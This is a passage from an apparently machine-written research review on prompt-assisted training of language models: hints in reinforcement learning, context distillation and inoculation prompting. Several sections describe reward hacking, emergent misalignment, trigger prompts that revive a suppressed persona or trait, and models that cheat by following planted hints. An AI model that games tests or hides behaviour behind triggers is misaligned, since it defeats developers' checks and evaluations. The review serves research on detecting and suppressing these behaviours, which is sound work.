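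Qu and colleagues' result depends on what else is in the training data. Without hints, adding 1,000 easy problems cut the model's accuracy on the hard training problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. With solution openings as hints, accuracy was 14.0% even with the easy problems included. On AIME 2025, which was not used in training, models trained on the two mixtures scored almost the same (61.9% and 62.0%), although the one trained with openings did better on a harder competition.

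Fine-tuning the model to copy the same human solutions in full lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%, probably because people write solutions very differently from the way the model reasons. When used as a prompt, a solution can help the model solve the problem in its own style, and the model can learn more easily from that answer.

If hints help by letting a model learn from problems it would otherwise learn nothing from, they should help weak models most. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found roughly this. Hints let a weak Llama model learn from 10% more of the training problems and raised its accuracy by 2.0 points over GRPO. A stronger Qwen model learned from only 0.3% more of the problems, but its accuracy still rose by 1.3 points, so the additional problems may not fully explain the improvement.

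### Faster learning and a higher final level

A hint might let a model reach a given level of performance sooner, or reach a level it would never reach without the hint. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on speed in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 64 programming problems, with or without a hint in the prompt, and compared versions that had reached the same accuracy on those problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

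| Training | Steps | Training problems | Same problems in another programming language | Same problems with a new story | Other problems of the same type | Unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| GRPO | 170 | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| With pseudocode | 70 | 60 | 57 | 38 | 23 | 27 |
| With the key idea | 60 | 60 | 56 | 35 | 22 | 29 |

With hints, the model learned the training problems in well under half as many steps as with plain GRPO, but on other problems of the same type it did no better than before training. Part of that gap comes from less practice, since plain GRPO after 60 steps had also reached only 24% on problems of the same type and 29% on unrelated ones, much like the run hinted with the key idea. At 110 steps, the hinted run scored 21% on problems of the same type, while plain GRPO scored 33% at 120 steps. Both scored 30% on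 unrelated problems. The hints seem to have helped the model learn particular solutions faster, more than methods that work on other problems. Each score comes from only 64 problems, so small differences mean little.

Training in fewer steps doesn't always take less computing, because steps with hints can take longer. Xia and colleagues trained every model for 500 steps, but a step with hints took 3.8 times as long for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model. In the same time, plain GRPO could have run for about 1,900 steps on Llama or 1,300 on Qwen. But Scaf-GRPO, which needed hints for only 17.4% of samples, reached its best result after about 12 hours, while plain GRPO took 13 hours to reach a lower one.

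Whether hints raise the final level is harder to establish, because plain GRPO might catch up with enough training. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on hard problems without hints was still improving late in the run. The best evidence for a higher level comes from *Teach to Learn*, where the hinted 8-billion-weight model passed 50% at around step 200 and reached about 53% near step 280, while plain GRPO stayed below 49%. But the hinted model made 32 extra attempts for each problem it failed, so it also had far more practice.

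### When the gains disappear with the hint

Training with hints can also leave a model less accurate than training without them. When Wang, Li and colleagues gave hinted attempts a constant weight throughout training, final accuracy without hints was 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for plain GRPO. Using more hints per failed problem sped up early progress, but accuracy later fell. The updates that helped the model solve problems with hints were often nearly at right angles to those that helped it solve problems without hints, so progress on one did little to improve the other.

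Their remedy reduces the weight of hinted attempts as unaided successes appear. If n is the share of problems the model always fails without help and m is the share with mixed results, the weight is proportional to

(n / (n + m))^5.

This is 0.24 when n is 60% and m is 20%, and 0.001 when the two shares are reversed. This schedule gave 53.8%, compared with 48.3% for a linear reduction and 51.3% for a reduction in stages.

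Mayley's hiding effect explains part of the problem. If two versions of a model solve a problem 1% and 30% of the time unaided, but both solve it 90% of the time with a hint, rewards for hinted attempts can't favor the better version. The result with constant weights is worse than hiding alone would predict, because training also shifted the model towards skills that are useful only with a hint. SKILL0 reports a similar dependence when skills were left in the context throughout training.

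Xia and colleagues measure this dependence as *hint reliance*. For a correct attempt τ at question q with hint h, it is

ρ = log P(τ | q + h) − log P(τ | q),

which is large if the model would hardly ever have written the attempt without the hint. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and ρ̄ is the average reliance of correct attempts, they prove that the success rate without the hint is at least

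p_h · e^(−ρ̄).

If the success rate with the hint is 50%, an average reliance of 1 guarantees a success rate of 18% without it, but an average reliance of 6 guarantees only 0.1%. The measure used in training is reliance divided by the length of the attempt, so the guarantee doesn't carry over exactly.

A hint that helps a model less at the time can teach it more. For one geometry problem, a hint writer penalized for the model's reliance on hints suggested in 18 words that the model introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and the model succeeded 13% of the time. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up the equations, and the model succeeded 38% of the time. Yet the models trained with penalized hints scored higher on the final tests, by 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen.

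Qu and colleagues got a similar result by changing one instruction. They told the model to continue from the solution's opening without repeating or mentioning any of it. The model then succeeded more often when given the opening but less often without it. They suggest that a model that goes back over the given steps learns how to reach the end of the opening from the problem alone, whereas one that continues without revisiting them learns only how to finish the solution.

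The timing of hints also matters. When Scaf-GRPO gave hints from the beginning, accuracy fell by 9.2%, to about 46%, which cancelled most of its advantage over plain GRPO. Withdrawing hints on a fixed schedule has had mixed results. *ADHint* (2025) reports that it made training collapse, while *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) got good results by giving hints only at critical steps and gradually removing them.

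Another way to avoid dependence is to give the model a hint during its attempts but delete it before updating the weights, as *Beacon* (2026) does for reasoning about images. This is close to context distillation. Scaf-GRPO keeps the hint during the update because, in its experiments, training became unstable when the prompt for the update differed from the prompt for the attempts.

### Repeating the cycle

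After a model has learned a prompted behavior through training, the developer can remove the prompt and use the space for something else. The stronger model may then manage new tasks with new instructions, and the developer can train those behaviors in too. Expert iteration repeats a similar loop, but it uses the same form of search each time instead of new instructions.

Revising a prompt is much faster than training a model. A developer can edit an instruction and use it in the next request, whereas training a fairly small model with Scaf-GRPO took about 12 hours on eight processors. Releasing a commercial model also involves testing it and moving customers to it. Someone who revises a prompt every day and retrains every three months would try about 90 prompts per round of training.

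Prompts can also accumulate improvements without changing the model's weights. In Cai, Guo and colleagues' *FLEX* (2025), an agent attempts problems, and a second model turns its successes and failures into a library of written lessons. The agent looks up relevant lessons for each new problem. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 40% to 63%, and training and testing an agent cost less than $100. Other agents can use the same library, which makes it more like Baldwin's social heredity than genetic inheritance.

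Whether the full cycle compounds depends on how much each new prompt adds. If a prompt adds 10 points in every round and training keeps 70% of that, three rounds add 21 points. If each prompt helps half as much as the one before, three rounds add about 12 points, and the total can never exceed 14. The gains compound only if a stronger model gains more from its next prompt than a weaker one did.

Hints that a model writes as it improves may help training more than hints the original model wrote in advance, but the evidence is thin because each hint experiment is a single training run. *Teach to Learn* found that fresh hints from the improving model led to 50.2% accuracy, compared with 48.1% for fixed hints from the original model. Training the model to write better hints raised accuracy to 53.8%. The model wrote every hint from a reference solution, so this method can't extend to problems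 that nobody has solved.

Other results suggest limits to repeating the cycle. The stronger model in the self-hinting study had few failed problems left that hints could help it solve, so another round would have needed harder problems. Context distillation with a teacher that changes along with the student is also a kind of repeated cycle, and it worked for Bhargava and colleagues but not for Ye and colleagues.

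### Whether in-context learning helps the weights learn

Hints speed up training by changing which attempts succeed. Being able to learn from a prompt early in training might also make it easier for a network to store a hard task in its weights later. This could happen if the two abilities share parts of the network, so that developing one partly develops the other.

In the small transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, in-context learning and a slower, partly weight-based strategy did share a layer in this way, but the slower strategy helped in-context learning rather than the reverse. Their result makes it plausible that in-context learning could help weight-based learning on other tasks, particularly those where the weights learn slowly.

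A direct test would train two identical networks on the same hard task, one with uninformative prompts and the other with useful prompts that are removed partway through. If the second network then learned the task in its weights with less total training, early in-context learning would have helped. Researchers would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the useful prompts had just given the network more correct answers to learn from.

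## How a prompt present during training can keep a behavior out of the default

Context distillation makes a prompted behavior the default by removing the prompt before training. If the prompt stays in the training examples, the behavior tends to remain tied to it and to weaken when the prompt is removed. This was a problem for developers who trained models with hints or skills in context and wanted the behavior to survive without them. But developers can also use the effect deliberately to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data.

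Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, compared training with and without a prompt. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned the original model on those lists. The original model named the owl as its favorite animal about 10% of the time. After training on the lists without a prompt, it did so 25% of the time. When the training examples included an instruction about loving owls, the model did not develop this general preference. An instruction to hate owls also prevented it, but one to love birds did not, so in this case the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the instruction.

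Removing the prompt before training can pass on a behavior even if the training answers don't show it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that works only on the given tests. They prompted a model to cheat like this, discarded every solution that did, and trained on the remaining 146 without the prompt. According to comments on the post, GPT-4o cheated more after this training and two newer models that had often cheated before it cheated less, but all the models cheated more than they did after training with the prompt left in. They had checked only the solutions when filtering, and in about a third of the reasoning traces the model still stated an intention to pass the tests.

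### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues' method, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training examples by adding an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The answers stay the same, and the developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

The simplest test used grade-school math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and aimed to teach only one of these traits. One problem is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer ends with "72 CLIPS EN TOTAL EN ABRIL Y MAYO". The inoculated version keeps the same question and answer and adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish."

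The researchers then gave the models ordinary requests without that instruction. The table shows how often a small Qwen model's answers had one trait without the other.

| Trait requested in the training prompt | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 3% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% |

The model in the first row learned both traits together. The other two models separated the traits, although no training example showed one without the other. The 35% figure rose to 75% when the test prompt also asked for concise answers, so the size of the effect depends on how researchers test it.

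A developer can also inoculate only some of the examples. After training on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also reduces *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also express hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause this problem, and the models showed much less of it when tested without the prompt. They still wrote insecure code, probably because the prompt described general malice rather than the coding habit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports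 a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion weights, in which the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

### Why the prompt reduces what the model learns

Tan and colleagues propose that training changes a model most where the model gives the example text a low probability. A Spanish answer is unlikely after an ordinary English question but not after an instruction to speak Spanish, so training with that instruction does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. The instruction doesn't mention the capital letters in the answers, so they remain unlikely and the model learns to use them.

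If this is right, a meaningless prompt should start to keep a trait out of the default once the model associates the prompt with that trait. To test this, the researchers first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too. In a second version, where the model learned to associate Alice with writing in capital letters, the prompt had a weaker effect than a direct instruction.

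Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*, put this reasoning into a formula. Let T* be the level of the trait in the training examples and T_p the level that the model shows with the training prompt before any training. The change in the trait when the prompt is absent is then

k(T* − T_p),

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over to use without the prompt. Suppose the examples show a trait 90% of the time, the untrained model shows it 10% of the time without a prompt, and k is 0.8. A prompt that raises the trait to 50% before training leaves a gap of 40 points, so the model ends at 42% without the prompt. A stronger prompt that raises it to 85% leaves a gap of 5 points, and the model ends at 14%. If the prompt raises the trait above 90%, the formula predicts that training will make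 it rarer than it was at the start, and Wichers and colleagues saw one such case.

A developer can compare candidate prompts without training on each one by measuring how strongly each prompt brings out the trait in the original model. In four experiments, this measure correlated with how well a prompt worked in training, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90.

The formula also predicts when the method will keep a model from learning something useful. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt asking for brevity. The model learned to be playful but not brief. But when the answers were playful and empathetic, a prompt asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already produced much of both traits.

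In one coding experiment, however, inoculation reduced reward hacking in a Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions, even though none of the prompts had made it cheat before training. The gap T* − T_p was therefore as large as it would have been without an inoculation prompt, and a smaller gap can't explain why inoculation helped. Perhaps the model learned during training to connect the cheating with the instruction. Prompts unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

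### Use against learned cheating

In that coding experiment, every training solution cheated by returning the answer to the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote correct programs more often after training than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions without learning to cheat by default.

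Anthropic has applied the method to reinforcement learning, where reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment. The company reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90% in its production training, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The prompt can state that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. However, the prompt can also lead the model to try more ways of cheating during training.

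Alex Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, points out that Anthropic's general prompts worked well, whereas the prompts in the paper had to describe the exact form of cheating. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts under the prompt, so training mostly reinforces cheating that the prompt already makes likely. Training examples that the model didn't write may show cheating that a general prompt would never have produced. But in *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, a model still cheated about half the time after training with a general prompt, and almost never after training with one that described how to cheat.

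Suppressing a behavior also doesn't teach the model a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims and found that inoculated models rarely corrected users.

### The trait that remains behind the prompt

Inoculated models still learn the trait. Tan and colleagues found that it returned fairly easily under prompts that resembled the training prompt, and sometimes under prompts that meant the opposite or only shared a topic with the training data.

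Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculation can strengthen a trait under the training prompt. They mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and were written in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time without the training prompt, but nearly 100% of the time with it. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

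Training a model on its own answers can reduce misalignment somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. With the training prompt present again, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 22% if it had trained on another model's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own output, but training on its own answers did not help a Qwen model.

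Similar wording is a poor guide to which prompts will bring a trait back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked instead at the model's *hidden state*, the numbers inside the network just before it begins to answer. They scored each test prompt t by

average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the hidden state for that question and prompt, and μ is the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The table shows how well this score and an ordinary measure of text similarity predicted the return of a trait, as rank correlations.

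| Trait and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

In the 7B models, misaligned answers averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. A safety test using only ordinary prompts would miss most of this misalignment. Measuring hidden states could help testers choose which other prompts to try, although the correlations don't show that similarity in hidden states causes the trait to return.

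### Prompts that have nothing to do with the trait

A behavior may become tied to a fixed training prompt even if the prompt doesn't explain the behavior. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven experiments from the two original papers, adding irrelevant training prompts such as a fact about Venus. In several experiments, these prompts also made some traits weaker once the prompt was removed. The model had apparently learned to show the traits when the prompt was present.

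In most of the experiments with clear results, a fixed inoculation prompt also weakened the trait the researchers wanted to keep. Using thousands of rephrasings of the prompt usually restored that trait, but often some of the unwanted one too. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the trait named in the prompt. Each of their results comes from a single training run. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts did not weaken either trait.

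Riché and Warncke's findings also conflict with one of Wichers and colleagues' measurements. If every trait became tied to the prompt, k in the formula would be small, but Wichers and colleagues found k close to 1 across 32 comparisons. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Wichers and colleagues used about 1,700 examples, while Riché and Warncke used around 10,000 in their version of the experiment. Riché and Warncke also found that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew.

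### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

If the trait returns because the model has learned to respond to a prompt, a developer could supply the trait during training in a way that no later prompt can reproduce. Riché, Tan and colleagues do this with an *inoculation adapter*, a low-rank adapter that produces the unwanted trait:

1. The developer trains the adapter on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait.
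2. The developer attaches it to the model, freezes it, and trains a second adapter on the real data, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. The developer removes the first adapter and keeps the second.

The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so there is less pressure on the second to learn it. Unlike a prompt, an adapter can supply an ability the model lacks. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher the model did not know. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although training included no unencoded French.

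The basic adapter added no new triggers in the three experiments that tested for them, while inoculation prompting added many. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none that worked better on these models than on the original. But the basic adapter suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of the wanted trait, but their suppression was weaker and they added some new triggers. Across nine experiments, the adapters gave the best average trade-offs, but the margins of error were too wide to show how large the improvement is.

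### A partial resemblance to the hiding effect

The inoculation papers' explanation resembles the hiding effect, in which learning makes up for genetic differences and so weakens selection on them. The papers do not discuss the Baldwin effect themselves. When an animal can learn a behavior, there is less pressure for its genes to change, just as there is less pressure for a model's weights to change when the prompt or the frozen adapter already supplies the behavior during training.

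The mechanisms differ, however. The hiding effect requires a population to select from, whereas inoculation works on a single model by reducing the gap between that model's answers and the training examples.

The hiding effect also doesn't store the behavior in the genes, whereas an inoculated model can learn the trait thoroughly and show it whenever something like the training prompt appears. In this respect the model is more like the soapberry bugs that guard their mates according to the sex ratio they encounter, since it has acquired a response to a cue.

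Irrelevant prompts could help separate the two processes. A fact about Venus doesn't elicit the trait, so using it as a prompt should have no effect if inoculation worked only by leaving less for training to change. If inoculation worked only by giving the model a cue, the fact should work as well as a prompt that names the trait. Riché and Warncke's results mostly fall between these predictions, and which prediction they are closer to varies between experiments.

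## How firmly an absorbed behavior is fixed

A model may show a behavior without its prompt and still lose it after a little more training, or drop it when a user asks for something else. Three tests separate these kinds of fixation:

| Test | What researchers do | Closest idea in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Remove the prompt | Genetic assimilation |
| Stability | Put the prompt back, or give a contrary one | Canalization |
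| Durability | Train the model further, or train a new model on its outputs | Inheritance over many generations |

A trait can appear without its original trigger and still depend on the environment. Waddington's selected flies no longer needed heat shock to develop crossveinless wings, but they developed them more often at 18°C than at 25°C.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a population could not lose the perfect genotype once every member had it, because the program had no mutation. A behavior absorbed into a model's weights is never fixed in this way, since any later training can change the weights.

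### Independence from the prompt

Most chat models run with some system prompt, and a behavior may depend on that prompt even if nobody thought of it as a trigger. Inoculated traits can look absent under ordinary prompts, so it helps to test for them in several settings. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on reactions that implied a belief about themselves, such as being worthless. The models still chose that belief more often than chance, both with no system prompt and with a standard assistant prompt.

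In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a behavior taught under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviors, 15 training prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's hidden states from their defaults. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the behavior tended to stay tied to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models. Behaviors taught under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. This may partly explain why a training prompt only sometimes keeps a trait out of the model's default behavior.

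One of the four behaviors, mentioning goblins, came from a real case. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt, and the reward used to train it happened to favor metaphors about creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

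### When the original prompt comes back

If a model has fully absorbed a prompt, putting the prompt back should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that it often makes the model worse. They used Ye and colleagues' method, on-policy context distillation. If q is the student's distribution over answers without the prompt and T is the teacher's with it, training minimizes

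D(q‖T).

This objective doesn't include q_c, the student's distribution with the prompt. The same weights produce q and q_c, so training that corrects q also changes q_c without correcting it.

Suppose a prompt multiplies the odds of a clarifying question by 81, which raises its probability from 10% to 90%. Training then brings the model to 90% without the prompt. If the prompt keeps its full effect, adding it back raises the odds from 9:1 to 729:1, and the model asks a question almost every time, even when it should just answer.

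To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added a second term:

D(q‖T) + βD(q̄‖q_c).

Here q̄ is the student's current distribution without the prompt, which the second term treats as fixed, and β is usually 0.5. The new term pulls the prompted answers towards the unprompted ones, which limits the prompt's effect. The average change in the probability of a correct answer is at most the square root of half the average divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

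The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives accuracy or games won, in percent, for some of them.

| Task and student | Ordinary distillation, no prompt | Ordinary distillation, prompt restored | With the new term, no prompt | With the new term, prompt restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
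| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.8 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.5 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 77.4 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

In eight of the 14 combinations, restoring the prompt after ordinary distillation lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. In the first row, the original model had scored 73.2% with the prompt, so distillation made the same prompt less useful. In the other six combinations, the prompt still helped or made little difference.

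In 12 of the 14 combinations, the new term reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned. The average reduction over all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The two exceptions are the last two rows, where the prompt still helped after ordinary distillation. On Frozen Lake, the new term removed that benefit, and the win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%.

Training the two versions of the student, q and q_c, separately to match the teacher worked less well. If the teacher splits its probability between two good answers, the two versions can settle on different answers, so that both stay fairly close to the teacher but disagree with each other.

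Each result comes from a single training run. The models also chose their moves and wrote their math solutions with some randomness, so some answers would have changed between two attempts even without a prompt. The medical results don't have this randomness, and they show the same pattern.

### Contrary instructions and lost plasticity

Prompting a model for the opposite behavior is a harder test of stability. Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted 100% of them. When instructed to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same instruction.

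Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained models to prefer either logic or personal values when making decisions, then prompted them to do the opposite. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the model still leaned in the trained direction compared with the original model. But this measure counts even a small remaining lean. In one task, a model chose the less-tested of two machines 74.3% of the time before training on personal values and 31.3% after. A prompt asking for logic raised the rate to 66.3%, which reversed about four fifths of the change, but the comparison still counts toward the 73.9%.

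Neither result shows that the models had lost plasticity. In the machine task, the prompt moved the trained model by 35 points but the original by only about 4, from 74.3% to 78.6%. The trained models started from a different default, and the prompt didn't move them all the way back. Similarly, in the threshold model of Waddington's flies, selection shifts the population without changing the effect of the heat shock.

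In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of each of six cultural-value disputes, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With further training, they gradually lost the ability to choose the other side when told to, and eventually gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. Their ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer, but it declined too.

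In most cases where the models failed to obey the prompt, they also could no longer recognize which answer expressed the opposing view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had almost completely lost both abilities and trained them only to match answers to views. After a small number of updates, recognition and obedience to the prompt both rose above 90%, while the default changed little. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, which may have helped. Even so, the models evidently hadn't permanently lost the ability to tell the views apart, and a developer can set a default firmly without losing the ability to override it.

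Amplifying a prompt's effect is sometimes enough to override an absorbed behavior without changing the weights. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities under a target prompt and under its default prompt, then amplifies the difference. This raised refusal rates by up to 45 percentage points on a test that required models to refuse off-topic requests.

Measuring resistance also requires knowing which decisions the new instruction should change. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked models to moderate posts and then gave them a stricter or looser policy. A stricter policy on medical misinformation changed only 10.2% of the decisions in which Llama-3.1-8B had allowed a claim. But the measure counts every allowed post as conflicting with the stricter policy, including posts that policy would also allow. In one hate-speech test, a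 version fine-tuned on the stricter policy reversed only 21.3% of 127 decisions to allow a post. The published percentages imply that 99 of the 127 posts were neither hateful nor offensive. The model removed five of those and 22 of the other 28, which looks more like following the policy than resisting it.

### Forgetting and relapse

Later training can wear away an absorbed behavior even when the two are unrelated. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models forget less when they train on their own outputs than when they are fine-tuned on outputs from another source. Ye and colleagues saw the same advantage in context distillation.

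Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy training is the key to retaining earlier abilities. They fine-tuned a model on tool use with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. When they chose settings for both learning and retention, ordinary fine-tuning was competitive with an on-policy method, although the on-policy method was less sensitive to the choice. Choosing settings only by the new task's score can therefore make ordinary fine-tuning look much more destructive than it has to be. These experiments measured broad abilities, so they are indirect evidence about how long a single trained-in habit lasts.

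Unwanted behaviors can also return after a developer has trained them away. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to the wrong answer. They then tried to remove the behavior and judged each method by how well it suppressed the cheating, whether the suppression survived more training, and whether the model kept its other abilities.

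In a model with 20 billion weights, the hint turned 70.3% of otherwise correct answers into the planted wrong one. Fine-tuning on honest solutions cut this to 5.9%, but such suppression was often shallow, and further training easily revived the behavior. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to avoid starting to cheat but not to stop once it had started. Their own method has four steps:

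1. The researchers save answers in which the original model cheats.
2. They cut each answer off at a random point.
3. The trained model continues from there, and also answers some questions from the beginning.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right answer.

This reduced the rate to 2.0% and gave the most durable suppression in most settings. In a smaller model, fine-tuning on honest solutions held up better against heavy retraining on the cheating examples.

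Measuring a relapse requires a comparison with a model that never had the original training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to follow cues in their prompts less often, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. In Gemma models, the training methods lost between 19 and 45% of their improvement. But a model without the original training also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning. After subtracting that increase, the relapse was indistinguishable from zero.

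A trigger may also still bring out a suppressed behavior. Dubiński and colleagues found this after inoculation, after mixing harmless data into the training set, and after later fine-tuning on helpful and honest answers. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites similar work on training models to forget information, in which the training often blocked the information near the model's output without erasing it.

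### Ten generations of a preference for owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through a lineage of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples in which the answer always named the owl, so the trait came from training rather than from a prompt. This model then continued 30,000 lists of random numbers. They kept only the continuations made of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. That copy produced the training data for the next, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such lineages.

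At each generation, the model answered 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The first models mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one round of training on numbers and to 21.1% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. The first drop was the largest, partly because the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the rate fell by about 10% of its value per generation.

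The researchers also measured the trait inside the network. They recorded how owl training had moved the internal activations of the first models in the other two lineages, and averaged those movements into a direction v. A model's score is

v · (h_model − h_original),

where h is the list of activations just before the model begins to answer. In one of the later layers, the tenth-generation models still had 57.5% of their first model's score, although they mentioned owls only 21.1% as often.

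These percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that 57.5% of the preference was left. A threshold could produce such a gap, as in the flies, if a moderate drop in the preference leaves far fewer cases above the point at which the model answers "owl". In that case, counting owl answers underestimates how much of the preference remains.

The gap between the models' internal scores and their answers widened when the prompt changed. The researchers had trained all the later models with Qwen's default system prompt. When they removed it, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, but their internal scores stayed positive on every question. The trait had lasted ten generations but still failed the test of independence, because it had become tied to a prompt that had nothing to do with owls.

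A positive score alone is weak evidence because a direction unrelated to owls also gave positive scores, about as large as those from a direction built by contrasting owls with dolphins. A better test added the tenth-generation models' change in activations to the original model. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with no system prompt, but in none when the change came from a lineage that had never had the trait. The tenth-generation models therefore still carried something that could produce the behavior, which a test of their answers alone would have missed.

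The exact rates apply only to these three lineages. The researchers chose two of them because many of the outputs from those lineages passed the filter. In a fourth lineage, only 1.5% of outputs passed, and the trait did not reach the later models.

Other traits usually fade or hold steady too. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. When each model started again from the original weights, the traits mostly persisted or weakened, in some runs for 20 rounds. Only 12 of the 270 runs with generated documents amplified a trait. Traits grew reliably only when each round continued from the previous round's weights and trained the model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. What the next model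 inherits therefore matters here too, because restarting from the original weights discards everything the outputs don't carry, while continuing lets small changes build up.

### Undoing a prompt and undoing training

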